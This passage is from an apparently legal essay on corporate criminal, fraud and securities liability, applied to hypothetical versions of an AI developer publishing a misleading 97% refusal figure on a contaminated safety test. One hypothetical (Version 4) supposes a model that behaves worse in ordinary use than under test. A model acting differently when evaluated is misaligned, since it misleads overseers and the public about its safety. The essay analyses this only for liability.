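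The buyers sued for deceit. They argued that a principal and his agent are one person in law, so it should not matter which of them spoke and which knew. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Armstrong v. Strain* (1951). Lord Justice Birkett quoted the trial judge, Devlin, who had said that nobody can "add an innocent state of mind to an innocent state of mind" and get a dishonest one. Devlin accepted that knowledge can be added to knowledge. But deceit requires a conscious awareness that somebody is being misled, and Strain knew about the subsidence only in the sense that he could have told the couple about it if asked. Nobody was aware of both the statement and the facts that made it false.

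This reasoning still allows some claims against companies. Strain would have been liable if he had deliberately kept Skinner ignorant so that Skinner would mislead a buyer, and Devlin cleared him of doing so only "with reservations". Lord Justice Singleton also warned that if a company officer writes something untrue while many other officers know the truth, a court may well conclude that the writer did not believe it or did not care whether it was true. The court would then be using the colleagues' knowledge as evidence of that one officer's state of mind.

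Criminal courts took the same position after a much worse event. On 6 March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The official inquiry blamed a sleeping assistant boatswain, among others, but also found the company "infected with the disease of sloppiness", as The Independent's *When tragedy strikes, who is to blame?* recounts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'*, the directors had not understood their responsibility for safety, and the company had not reacted to five earlier sailings with open doors. Management answered a request for indicator lights on the bridge with "Nice, but don't we pay someone to do this?"

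Prosecutors charged the ferry company and seven individuals with manslaughter. Mr Justice Turner accepted that a company could commit the crime, a ruling that Douglas discusses in *Master or Servant*. But he would not let prosecutors combine the failings of several people into one guilty mind. They had to show that someone senior enough to count as the company in law was personally guilty. They could not, and the trial collapsed in October 1990. The Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in '87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* reports that Turner found too little evidence against the company and five of the individuals, and that prosecutors then dropped the charges against the other two.

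The rule is harder to defend here than in the bungalow case. Devlin's argument is about dishonesty, which does seem to need one person who is aware of the deception. Manslaughter by carelessness requires no deception, and several modest management failures can together make a ferry very dangerous. Parliament eventually accepted this for deaths. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a jury considers how senior management organised the company's activities and need not find a guilty director. The Act does not apply to false statements.

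### From directing minds to senior managers

For fraud, Parliament kept the requirement of a guilty individual but lowered the rank that person must hold. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, if one of its senior managers committed it. This change took effect on 26 December 2023, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* then extended the test to every criminal offence from 29 June 2026 and repealed the earlier version. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) calls the extension "an extraordinary shift in the law" and notes that it went through Parliament quietly and unchanged. For a fraudulent system card, the important date is still 2023, because the earlier Act already covered fraud.

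Section 250 defines a senior manager as an individual who plays a "significant role" in making decisions about how to manage or organise the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in actually managing or organising them. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the organisation commits it too. Apparent authority is the authority that outsiders would reasonably think the person had. Dechert's *Beyond the Directing Mind* (2026) explains that the company need not have authorised the crime, as long as the act was of a type the manager was authorised to do, as when a finance director falsifies accounts.

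Good compliance procedures are no defence, though they may persuade prosecutors not to charge the company, or lead to a lower fine if it is convicted. The manager need not intend to benefit the company. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) warns that a company can be liable even if it is the victim of its manager's crime. In that respect the British rule is harsher than respondeat superior, which requires an intent to benefit the company.

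The rule applies to organisations of any size, British or foreign, as Baker McKenzie's *The new senior manager test* (2026) points out. It does not apply if all the criminal conduct took place outside the UK and the organisation would not have been guilty had it carried out that conduct itself. This exception would give an American developer only limited protection, because English fraud law can cover a statement made abroad if the resulting gain or loss occurs in England.

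The common law test also survives, though it will seldom matter because most directing minds are also senior managers. In *El Ajou v Dollar Land Holdings*, a civil case that the SFO relied on against Barclays, a non-executive chairman took no active part in running the company, but the board had let him take complete control of one transaction, and his knowledge counted as the company's for that transaction. Someone like him might not play a "significant role" in managing a substantial part of the business, so prosecutors could still need the older test.

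Under section 250, Varley would plainly have been a senior manager, so the committee's ignorance would no longer have protected Barclays. But the bank might well have escaped conviction anyway, because if no senior manager is guilty, there is no offence to attribute to the company. Courts found too little evidence against Varley, and the three remaining defendants were acquitted in February 2020, according to Fountain Court Chambers.

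### Who counts at an AI developer

A person's job title does little to establish whether they are a senior manager. CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) expects this to depend on the facts of each case and even to change over time. Looking beyond titles matters at AI developers that call most of their technical employees "member of technical staff", whether they manage a large programme or joined last month.

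A chief executive would qualify as a senior manager. In most companies, a head of safety would too, if they run a large department and help decide how the company develops and releases its models. Dechert lists technology, compliance and risk among the functions whose leaders may qualify, and safety is at least as central to an AI developer. Ana, Ben and Chloe would not qualify if they only run tests, prepare data and write documents.

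A head of evaluations who leads 20 people in a company of 3,000 is a harder case. The company could argue that evaluations are a tiny part of its activities. Prosecutors could answer that no model is released without the team's results, so the head of evaluations helps to manage the release of every product. The prosecutors' argument seems stronger if the head of evaluations can delay a release, and weaker if the team only passes its results to someone else who decides. Courts have yet to settle whether to measure a "substantial part" of a company's activities by headcount, money or importance.

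Giving the head of evaluations real power over releases is probably good for safety, but it also makes the company more likely to share criminal liability for any offence that person commits. Section 250 therefore gives developers some incentive to keep the role junior, although doing so would not protect them from the offence of failing to prevent fraud.

### Failure to prevent fraud

The 2023 Act also created a separate offence of failing to prevent a fraud, as distinct from committing one. It has been in force since 1 September 2025, and section 250 leaves it in place. The offence covers only large organisations, defined as those that met at least two of three conditions in the previous financial year: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. An AI developer with 150 employees could therefore be covered if its turnover and its assets,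 such as computing equipment, were large enough.

The person who commits the fraud can hold any rank but must be "associated" with the company, which includes any employee, agent or subsidiary and anyone else who performs services for the company or on its behalf. A freelance writer who prepares the system card could qualify. An independent laboratory that only sells the developer a test might not, because it may be serving a customer rather than acting on the developer's behalf. The associated person must also intend the fraud to benefit the company or, in some cases, its clients.

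The company has a defence if it can prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. For a developer, these procedures might include searching the training data for test requests and having a second person compare each published figure with the underlying results. They might protect the company from liability here, but would not under respondeat superior.

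Prosecutors must still prove that an associated person committed one of the frauds listed in the Act, and did so dishonestly. If a company's staff were honest, it has not committed the offence, even if its procedures were very poor and it published inaccurate figures.

### The 97% figure in an English court

The obvious charge over a false system card is fraud by false representation, under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006. The offender must dishonestly make a false representation, intending to make a gain or to cause someone a loss or a risk of loss. A representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and the person making it knows that it "is, or might be," so. The High Court set out this wording in the Barclays judgment. It covers a writer who says "The model refused 97% of the harmful biology requests in our test" while knowing that most of the requests had leaked.

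In Version 1, where one person knows everything and publishes the figure to sell the model, the company's liability depends on who that person is.

| Who commits the fraud | Directing mind test | Senior manager rule | Failure to prevent fraud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chloe, with no managerial role | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty, unless its procedures were reasonable |
| The head of evaluations | Guilty only if the board gave this person full control over the card | Depends on the person's real role | Guilty, unless its procedures were reasonable |
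| The chief executive, deceiving a committee that must approve the card | Probably not guilty, after Barclays | Guilty | Guilty, unless its procedures were reasonable |

The words "might be" matter most in Version 3, because the manager who cancelled the rerun knew that the 97% might be wrong but not that it was. Prosecutors would therefore not need to argue that deliberate avoidance counts as knowledge. They would still have to prove that the manager was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people and was responsible for the statement. If the manager had not approved the card, they would need to show something like the scheme that Devlin considered in Strain's case, in which one person keeps another ignorant so that the other will mislead the public. A manager who only wanted to avoid a delay and gave no thought to the card would be hard to convict. If the manager did commit fraud,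 the company could be liable through section 250 if the manager was senior enough. Whatever the manager's seniority, the company could also be liable for failing to prevent the fraud, unless the defence to that offence applied.

None of the three routes works in Version 2. Ana, Ben and Chloe each acted honestly. Even if they were all senior managers, with Ana as chief scientist, Ben as head of data and Chloe as head of safety, there would be no offence to attribute to the company. Prosecutors could try to use the words "might be" against Chloe, since any sensible writer knows that a figure might be wrong, but such ordinary doubt is not dishonest. Singleton's suggestion would not help them either, because only Ben knew about the leak, and his knowledge is poor evidence of what Chloe believed. Parliament could have followed Australia, where a company's culture can itself supply the fault for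 some crimes, but section 250 changed only whose guilt can be attributed to the company.

Version 4 also fails because no person is guilty. Prosecutors could not treat the model as the offender instead. Section 250 defines a senior manager as an "individual", and a model is not a legal person, so it could not commit fraud as the company's associate.

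## Collective knowledge: adding up what different employees know

Respondeat superior and the English rules both fail in Version 2, where Ana, Ben and Chloe each know only part of the truth about the 97% figure. Some US courts have instead applied the theory of collective knowledge, under which a company knows the sum of what its employees know. Collective intent goes further and treats that combined knowledge as a guilty purpose, even though no employee had one. Courts have accepted collective knowledge much more readily than collective intent, though very few cases have clearly depended on either.

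### The customer with several checks

Lawyers usually trace collective knowledge to *United States v. Bank of New England*, a 1987 decision by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. James McDonough visited the bank's Prudential Branch several times a month to withdraw large sums in cash. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, he handed a teller two to four checks at once. Each was for less than $10,000, but together they totaled more than that, and the teller gave him all the cash in one bundle.

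Federal rules required a bank to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. A bank committed a crime if it "willfully" failed to report, and a felony if the failure was part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in a year. To prove willfulness, prosecutors had to show that the bank knew of the reporting requirement and specifically intended to break it.

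The trial judge told jurors that the bank knew whatever any one employee had learned on the job, and also the sum of what all its employees had learned. If Employee A knew one facet of the requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". Jurors could find intent if an employee had willfully failed to file a report or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". To judge its indifference, they should consider how well the bank had taught its staff the law, checked that they obeyed it and carried out its own policies.

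The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts. McDonough and two former head tellers, Patricia Murphy and Carol Orlandella, went free.

On appeal, the bank argued that the trial judge had let jurors convict it for "negligently maintaining a poor communications network". Judge Bownes disagreed, writing that companies divide their operations into small components and that a company's knowledge of an operation is the aggregate of those components. He held that the instruction was "not only proper but necessary" because the bank was compartmentalised like any large company.

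### How much the court had to add up

Knowledge of the transactions was less divided among employees than this reasoning suggests. According to the opinion, a single teller took all of McDonough's checks and handed over all the cash each time, and so saw the whole transaction. Elliott's *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* instead describes him as using a different teller for each check, so that none of them saw the total. On the opinion's account, only the staff's knowledge of the reporting rule still had to be added up.

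At least one employee may have known all of that too. A former teller, Simona Wong, testified that Murphy knew the withdrawals were reportable and had once deliberately decided not to report McDonough because he was "a good customer". If the jurors believed Wong, Murphy was individually guilty, and respondeat superior was enough to convict the bank. Nyquist and colleagues think the appeals court actually relied on this reasoning. Murphy's own acquittal would not have protected the bank, just as the hotel manager's acquittal did not protect his employer in the Portland boycott case.

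But Wong described one deliberate omission, and the jury convicted the bank of 31. The bank's indifference may have mattered more for the others. Employees speculated that McDonough was a bookie and suspected that he was arranging his withdrawals to avoid the reports. Under the branch manual, they were supposed to treat several transactions by one customer as a single transaction if they came to $10,000 or more. The First Circuit held that jurors could see flagrant indifference in the staff's failure to ask whether they should report him. These employees suspected something and didn't ask, so they were not innocent in the way that Ana, Ben and Chloe are. The case is therefore good authority for adding up what employees know, but it doesn't show that a court can convict a company whose employees were all entirely honest.

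### Why intent is harder to add

Crudo and Schalkwyk (2017), in *Prosecuting the Corporate Mind*, explain the difference by calling sufficient knowledge a question of quantity and sufficient intent a question of quality. Anyone who had both Ben's list of leaked requests and Ana's test results would know more than either of them. Employees' intentions don't combine in this way. If Ana wants to run a fair test and Chloe wants to finish the card on time, adding those aims together doesn't produce an intent to deceive customers.

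Several courts have distinguished between collective knowledge and collective intent. In the LBS Bank case of 1990, a federal judge in Pennsylvania accepted that a company has the collective knowledge of its employees, but still required evidence that at least one of them had specifically intended to join the conspiracy to defraud. Massachusetts courts allow employees' knowledge to be combined for offences that require only knowledge, but not for those that require intent or recklessness. In a 2009 case against Philip Morris, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. considered the theory that a company intends to defraud if its public statements contradict what its employees collectively know, and said it was "dubious" that this was sound law. A prosecutor might try a very similar theory against an AI developer.

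Courts have occasionally been less careful about identifying an employee with the necessary intent. Crudo and Schalkwyk describe a 1986 fraud case in Louisiana in which the judge said he had to find such an employee, but then held the company liable because it had been blind to obvious truths, without discussing any particular employee's intent.

Commentators disagree about how widely courts accept the collective knowledge doctrine. Elliott says that most federal circuits have adopted it. Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, says that most just apply respondeat superior and require that a single employee have all the knowledge needed for conviction. Diamantis's account seems closer to the decided cases, and Elliott concedes that courts rarely use the doctrine.

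### False certificates to the government

Two later cases arose under the False Claims Act, a civil law against knowingly submitting false claims for payment to the federal government. A company that violates it pays three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance of the truth and reckless disregard of it, and does not require proof of intent to defraud. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

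Edwin Harrison brought such a suit against Westinghouse, which managed much of a nuclear site in South Carolina for the Department of Energy. In 1992 Westinghouse hired General Physics, where Harrison was a vice president, to train workers for a radioactive waste facility. One General Physics employee, Michael Kirkpatrick, had been working inside Westinghouse, where he helped prepare confidential documents about the contract. He also helped General Physics write its bid. General Physics nevertheless certified that it had no conflict of interest, and Westinghouse passed the certificate to the department.

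William Bowers sent the certificate, but Westinghouse said there was no evidence that he knew of the conflict. James Smith, the manager in charge, knew that General Physics was bidding, and a colleague had warned him about Kirkpatrick's access. But Westinghouse said there was no evidence that Smith knew of the certificate. The company argued that it could not have acted knowingly unless a single employee knew about both the conflict and the certificate.

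The Fourth Circuit appeals court rejected this argument in *US ex rel. Harrison v. Westinghouse Savannah River Company* (2003). Judge Shedd wrote that under Westinghouse's rule, companies would set up separate "certifying" offices that did nothing but sign certificates. Smith alone knew everything that made this certificate false, and the court could combine his knowledge with Bowers's innocent act of sending it. Westinghouse had to pay $7,500 for each of 26 requests for funds, a total of $195,000.

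Harrison and the government wanted a broader rule that would let jurors combine what everyone involved knew, but the Fourth Circuit said it did not need to adopt one. Its example of a true collective knowledge case was a company in which Smith knew about the confidential documents but not the bid, a second employee knew only about the bid, and a third knew only about the certificate.

The buyers in the English bungalow case lost on similar facts because deceit required somebody to be aware of the deception. The False Claims Act has no such requirement, so one employee can have the required knowledge while another makes the statement.

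### The collective pool

In *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the D.C. Circuit faced the question that the Westinghouse court had left open. Science Applications advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on possible rules for recycling radioactive material. It had promised to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any it found, but it was also working for businesses involved in recycling such material at a government site in Tennessee.

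The trial judge told jurors to treat what all the employees knew as "one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims, the jurors could find that the company had acted knowingly. The jury found 60 false claims and 17 false statements, and the company faced a judgment of about $6.5 million. Only $78 of this was for breaking its contract, and nearly all the rest depended on the finding that the company had acted knowingly.

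The appeals court threw out the False Claims Act verdict and sent that part of the case back for a new trial. Judge Tatel pointed out that the jury could have found the company liable even if nobody there knew about both the Commission's contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. An ordinary failure of communication would have been enough for liability, but Congress had not wanted the Act to punish honest mistakes or simple negligence.

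The government relied on the bank case and its concern that companies could avoid liability by dividing knowledge among their own divisions. Tatel answered that Congress had already addressed this by including deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard in its definition of "knowingly". If a contractor's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, a plaintiff could try to prove either one. If the plaintiff could prove neither, the company was not liable.

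This reason for rejecting aggregation is convincing under a law that covers recklessness, because a court can ask directly whether the company's arrangements were reckless, but it is weaker under a law that requires actual knowledge. Tatel also thought there was enough evidence to hold the company liable without aggregation, since some employees knew about both the Commission's rules and the other work. The D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial because it could not be confident that the jurors had relied on that evidence.

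### Pacific Gas and Electric

In September 2010 a gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) ruptured and caught fire in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and injuring 58. Prosecutors charged the company with willfully violating the Pipeline Safety Act, for example by failing to keep accurate records and to identify threats to its pipelines. They charged no individuals.

A prosecutor told the grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring charges, that PG&E could act willfully through the actions of all its employees. The company asked the judge to dismiss the indictment, arguing that no court had ever combined the intent of different employees. The judge refused in December 2015. He reasoned that PG&E had an affirmative duty to follow the safety rules, and that if its employees' knowledge showed it had failed in that duty, the company could be said to have disregarded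 that duty "willfully". He also stressed that the prosecutor had not asked the grand jury to add up innocent pieces of information.

Some lawyers read the PG&E verdict as the first real acceptance of collective intent. Business Crimes Bulletin's *Utility Company Convicted for Regulatory Violations Based on Corporate Collective Knowledge* (2016) has that reading in its title. Solow, a former head of the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, wrote in *What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted?* that PG&E was the first company in decades that a court had held liable on a theory of collective intent. According to Solow, the jury heard that the company's legal duty could establish its willfulness.

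Nyquist and colleagues disagree. They cite the judge's July 2016 order on jury instructions, which allowed the trial jury to find that PG&E had acted willfully only if a particular employee had. Their account is probably right, since it refers to a specific numbered instruction. If so, a collective theory was enough to charge PG&E but not to convict it. In August the jury convicted PG&E of five safety violations and of obstructing the accident investigation. It acquitted the company of six other safety violations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

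Another judge in the same federal district cited the PG&E ruling in a case against FedEx, which prosecutors accused of conspiring with online pharmacies to deliver illegal prescriptions. Extending collective intent to conspiracy would have been a much bigger step, because conspiracy requires an agreement, not just neglect of a duty. But the case ended before the judge had to settle the final instructions, and even the prosecutors seem to have thought the disputed instructions concerned only knowledge.

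### When aggregation has worked

The PG&E ruling relied on older cases, mostly about trucking companies. In one from 1974, *United States v. T.I.M.E.-D.C.*, employees collectively knew that their company was breaking driver safety rules, and the company declined to act. Nyquist and colleagues find that the companies in these cases all had a specific regulatory duty, such as limiting drivers' hours or making them keep logs. The courts read "willfully" broadly, to cover plain indifference to the rules as well as deliberate violations. The facts also indicated that the companies had disregarded the rules rather than made an innocent mistake.

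These conditions help explain why the courts could hold a company liable without identifying a guilty individual. If the law orders a company to file a report, failing to file it is the offence, and prosecutors don't need to find anyone who did something wrong. Indifference can describe how a company runs its business as well as one person's attitude. Evidence of disregard also largely removes the worry about punishing honest confusion. The Bank of New England case met all these conditions.

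A false system card fits them less well. Fraud law prohibits deception but generally does not require a company to report anything, although a law requiring developers to report on their models could create that duty. Version 2 also lacks disregard, because nobody ignored a warning. The case would be stronger if Ben had reported similar leaks in three earlier tests and the company had still not arranged for anyone to check.

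### Should a company profit from what its staff don't share?

The argument for collective knowledge has several steps:

1. A company divides work among its employees because it gains from doing so.
2. When it divides the work, it also divides what they learn.
3. The company controls how information moves between employees, so it could bring the pieces together.
4. If courts examine one employee at a time, a company that leaves the pieces apart is safer than a person who works alone and knows everything.
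5. Nobody should gain legal protection from ignorance that their own way of working created.

A court should therefore treat the company as knowing the sum.

Companies gain from dividing work, but this also divides knowledge. Diamantis gives good reasons to worry about the resulting incentives. A company can spread information so thinly that nobody "knows" it. Internal audits help prevent crime, but they can also produce the knowledge that turns lawful conduct into a crime, so a company may sometimes face less legal risk if it doesn't audit.

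The claim that a company could bring the pieces together is weaker. An AI developer could easily compare one list of leaked requests with one set of results, but it could not compare every fact its staff know with every sentence it publishes. The conclusion also goes further than the premises. They show that a company may deserve blame for keeping the pieces apart, but poor organisation is usually treated as negligence, which is less serious than the knowledge the conclusion attributes to the company.

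Hagemann and Grinstein made a similar objection in a 1997 article, *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge*. As Elliott summarises it, they called the broadest version of the doctrine "a frightening bedtime story" that could easily cover innocent conduct. They argued that the companies in the bank case and its predecessors had been willfully blind, and that the courts had implicitly required willful blindness before adding up what employees knew. The bank employees' suspicions about McDonough support their reading.

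Elliott replies that the objection leads to a contradiction if the blindness belongs to the company and not to any one employee, because the company must then both know all the facts and be avoiding them. But Elliott shares the worry about innocent conduct, and gives the example of a firm that prepares tax returns. One employee submits a return without knowing that it contains false information, while a colleague who does know is at home sick. Under the broad doctrine, the firm has knowingly submitted a false return, though it is difficult to see what it did to deserve a conviction for dishonesty.

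Diamantis argues that the law counts either none or potentially all of the information scattered through a company as knowledge, and proposes a compromise based on the difference between information and knowledge. Someone who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has all the information needed to work out whether they have five dollars, but doesn't know the answer until they add the amounts and get $4.94. Diamantis argues that courts should consider how much it would have cost the company to manage the information properly, and how obvious the conclusion would have been to similar companies with the same information.

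By this test, the developer in Version 2 has a weak defence. Comparing Ben's list with Ana's results would take a few minutes, and if other developers routinely check their tests for leaks, the problem would have been obvious to them. Its defence would be much better if finding the leak required months of work with a method nobody else used. The test gives companies a sensible incentive to handle information well, but it resembles negligence because it compares a company's conduct with what others would have done. A company that failed the test would be careless, but some people will still doubt that it knew anything.

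### The Justice Department steps back

Federal prosecutors have recently shown little interest in using these theories. In guidelines on foreign bribery cases issued on 9 June 2025, the Justice Department told prosecutors to focus on individuals' crimes and not to "attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures". The next day Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Criminal Division, said that enforcement in this area should focus on individual misconduct and not on "collective knowledge theories". At a conference in December, he said the department did not want to hold companies liable for diffuse knowledge. He acknowledged that there might be exceptions.

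Nyquist and colleagues think the department is mainly giving up collective intent, which courts had mostly rejected. They advise companies not to relax, because prosecutors might still argue that a company kept its departments apart on purpose, or that its policies were themselves evidence of a guilty state of mind. The limitation period for an offence can also outlast an administration. The department's statements do not bind state prosecutors, such as those in Massachusetts, and investors who sue have their own arguments about a company's state of mind.

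### Three charges against the developer in Version 2

Suppose first that a law made it an offence for a company to knowingly publish a misleading safety figure. Under the instruction in the bank case, jurors could find that the company knew everything Ana, Ben and Chloe knew between them.

The developer could reply that nobody had calculated the 70% refusal rate for unseen requests, so it had the information but not the knowledge. But prosecutors might not need that rate. They could combine Ben's knowledge that most of the requests had leaked with Chloe's knowledge that she was publishing a score from that test, which together show that the published score is misleading. The argument could succeed in Massachusetts, where courts add up employees' knowledge if the offence requires only knowledge. A federal court that followed the bank case might accept it too, but the developer could point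 out that its employees, unlike the bank's, suspected nothing.

A charge that requires intent to deceive would almost certainly fail. Even if a court treated the company as knowing that the figure was misleading, it would still have to find that the company published it in order to mislead people, and none of the three employees wanted that. Flagrant indifference would not be enough, because in the bank case it showed willful disregard of a reporting rule, not an intent to deceive.

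Third, the developer might sell its model to a federal agency, with Chloe certifying the test result to obtain payment. The wording of her certificate could then decide the case. If she certifies that none of the test requests appeared in the training data, Ben alone knows the facts that make this false. After Westinghouse, a court could combine his knowledge with Chloe's innocent signature. The developer might answer that Smith also knew about the bid for government money, whereas Ben knew nothing about the sale. If Chloe instead certifies that the model refuses 97% of harmful requests, Ben knows about the leak but not how the model performed. A plaintiff would need to combine Ben's knowledge with Ana's, and the D.C. Circuit would not allow that.

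The plaintiff could still argue that the developer acted with reckless disregard by having no procedure to compare training data with test requests. One oversight would probably not be enough, because the D.C. Circuit equates reckless disregard with "aggravated gross negligence", but repeated leaks that the company never addressed might be.

### Version 4 and the developer's own logs

Collective knowledge doesn't help in Version 4, because no employee has noticed that the model behaves worse in ordinary use than under test. But the company's computers might contain the missing fact. If the developer stores users' conversations, its logs could show the model carrying out about 300 of every 1,000 harmful requests. An automated monitor might have counted these cases and displayed the total on a page that nobody had opened. The instruction in the bank case would not cover these records, because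 it referred to what *employees* know within the scope of their employment.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a defamation case about an advertisement. The newspaper's files contained stories that contradicted the advertisement, but the Court held that this did not establish that the paper "knew" the advertisement was false. The knowledge had to be "brought home" to the people responsible for publishing it. Solow treats the decision as a rejection of collective knowledge in general. That is a broad reading of a defamation case in which the Court was protecting the press, but the Court's distinction between having a record and knowing its contents applies just as well to an AI developer's logs.

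Under Diamantis's test, the logs might count as knowledge if they took little effort to analyse and other developers routinely analysed theirs. The monitor's unopened page would be the strongest example, since someone would only have had to read it. Even then, a court might more naturally call the company negligent for not reading the page, or willfully blind if somebody had decided not to read it.

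## Whose state of mind counts when investors are misled

Suppose investors buy an AI developer's shares after reading that its model refuses 97% of harmful biology requests, and the price falls when the real figure comes out. They may sue under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud. The rule requires scienter, which means an intent to deceive or, in most courts, serious recklessness. Federal appeals courts differ over whose scienter counts as the company's, but in their leading decisions they all look for at least one person who had it. Two other securities laws require less than scienter.

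### Which developers have public shareholders

Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have had public shareholders for years. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed a registration statement, which the SEC requires before a company sells shares to the public. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

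OpenAI is still private. It filed confidential paperwork with the SEC in June, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would go public in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026).

Rule 10b-5 also covers private share sales, so OpenAI's current investors can use it. But large suits are much easier to bring once a company is publicly listed. Someone who buys shares privately must generally show that they relied on the false statement. Shareholders in a listed company can usually use a presumption that the market price reflects important public statements, so they don't need to have read the system card.

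Few of these suits have been about safety. The consultancy CRA counted 87 AI-related class actions filed between 2021 and March 2026 (*AI-related securities litigation*, 2026). In 67 of them, investors complained about what companies had claimed about demand for their AI products or their ability to sell them. Only 25 involved limitations or failures of the AI itself.

### What investors must prove

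Judge Shalina Kumar lists the six elements of a private suit in *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (2025): a material misstatement or omission, scienter, a connection with the purchase or sale of a security, reliance, economic loss, and proof that the misstatement caused the loss. Investors can often establish most of these from the system card, its later correction and the share price, but scienter depends on what people inside the company knew.

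Investors also have to make their case for scienter before they can see the company's internal documents. Under a 1995 law, the complaint must give specific facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter, and investors usually cannot demand documents until the judge has decided whether to dismiss the suit. In 2007 the Supreme Court explained that fraud must be at least as compelling an explanation as any innocent one. The suit can therefore proceed if the two explanations are equally likely, but not if an honest mistake is more likely.

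Investors have to show more than carelessness. The Sixth Circuit appeals court describes recklessness as "akin to conscious disregard", typically shown by several obvious warning signs. If Chloe publishes the 97% figure honestly and has seen no warning signs, investors need to find someone else whose state of mind counts.

### The people behind the statement

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, took a narrow view of whose state of mind counts in *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004). It looks at the officials who made or issued the statement, ordered or approved it, or supplied information or wording for it, and not generally at the collective knowledge of everyone at the company. This is close to Devlin's reasoning in the bungalow case.

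Before 2014, according to the law firm Morvillo Abramowitz (2014), courts generally chose between respondeat superior and collective knowledge. That year the Sixth Circuit tried to find a middle position in a case against Omnicare, a pharmacy company. As Kumar summarises it, the court may consider the state of mind of:

- the person who made the statement;
- anyone who authorised, requested, prepared, reviewed or approved it, or furnished information for it;
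- any high managerial agent who ratified, recklessly disregarded or tolerated it after publication.

The last group is the main addition to Southland. A senior manager who had no part in writing a system card, but later learns that it is false and does not correct it, can supply the company's scienter.

### One million SUVs

The Second and Seventh Circuits have focused instead on whether investors must identify the guilty person in their complaint. In *Teamsters Local 445 v. Dynex Capital* (2008), the Second Circuit said that they need not, and that they can raise a strong inference about the company's state of mind "without doing so with regard to a specific individual defendant", as quoted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cahill Gordon Discusses Second Circuit Decision on Corporate Scienter in Securities Fraud* (2020).

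The Seventh Circuit had reached a similar view that January in *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc* (2008), a suit against a maker of equipment for fibre-optic networks. Courthouse News reports that Tellabs's chief executive had announced that a new product was "available now" and that Sprint had signed a $100 million contract for it, though no sales had closed. Judge Posner let the suit proceed.

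In Posner's best-known example, quoted in The D&O Diary's *Tellabs 7th Circuit Redux* (2008), General Motors announces that it sold a million SUVs in 2006 when it had sold none. A company would not publish such a figure without approval from senior officials, and anyone senior enough to approve it would know whether General Motors had sold any SUVs. At least one of them must therefore have known the announcement was false, even if nobody outside the company could say which one.

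This reasoning treats the size of the falsehood as evidence that one person knew the truth, and does not combine what several people each partly knew. If General Motors had really sold 950,000 SUVs, a counting error could easily explain the discrepancy, and the inference would fail. Posner noted that an executive might base a statement on a junior employee's mistake and be guilty of nothing worse than failing to catch it.

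The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and so matters most to Anthropic and OpenAI, has been cautious. In *Glazer Capital Management v. Magistri* (2008), it accepted that a statement might be so important and so dramatically false that some official must have known it was untrue, but it found no such statement in that case.

### Three employees who knew about the gowns

The Second Circuit's later decision in *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020) showed how little its rule in *Dynex* might help investors. The case concerned surgical gowns that two companies had promoted as meeting safety standards. A former director at one of them, Kimberly-Clark, had testified in a consumer case that its chief executive "was informed" of the gowns' problems. The jury in the consumer case found that the companies had intentionally misled consumers.

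The investors alleged that three employees knew about the problems, but did not explain what part those employees played in writing or reviewing the statements. The court therefore refused to attribute the employees' knowledge to the companies, as Simpson Thacher's *Knowledge of Employees Who Played No Role in the Alleged Misstatements* (2020) explains. The court also would not infer that senior executives must have known just because the gown was a "key product". According to Paul, Weiss' *Second Circuit Significantly Increases the Burden of Pleading Corporate Scienter*, the court did not consider the claims about safety standards "dramatic" enough to support Posner's kind of inference.

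Freshfields' *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal Heightening the Burden for Pleading Corporate Scienter* suggests that investors could have succeeded by specifically alleging that particular senior officers, identified by name, received and ignored warnings. But such details are usually in emails and minutes that investors cannot obtain until their complaint survives a motion to dismiss. The rule protects companies from suits over every employee's private doubts, but it also ends some suits that internal documents would have supported.

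### Cruise's robotaxis

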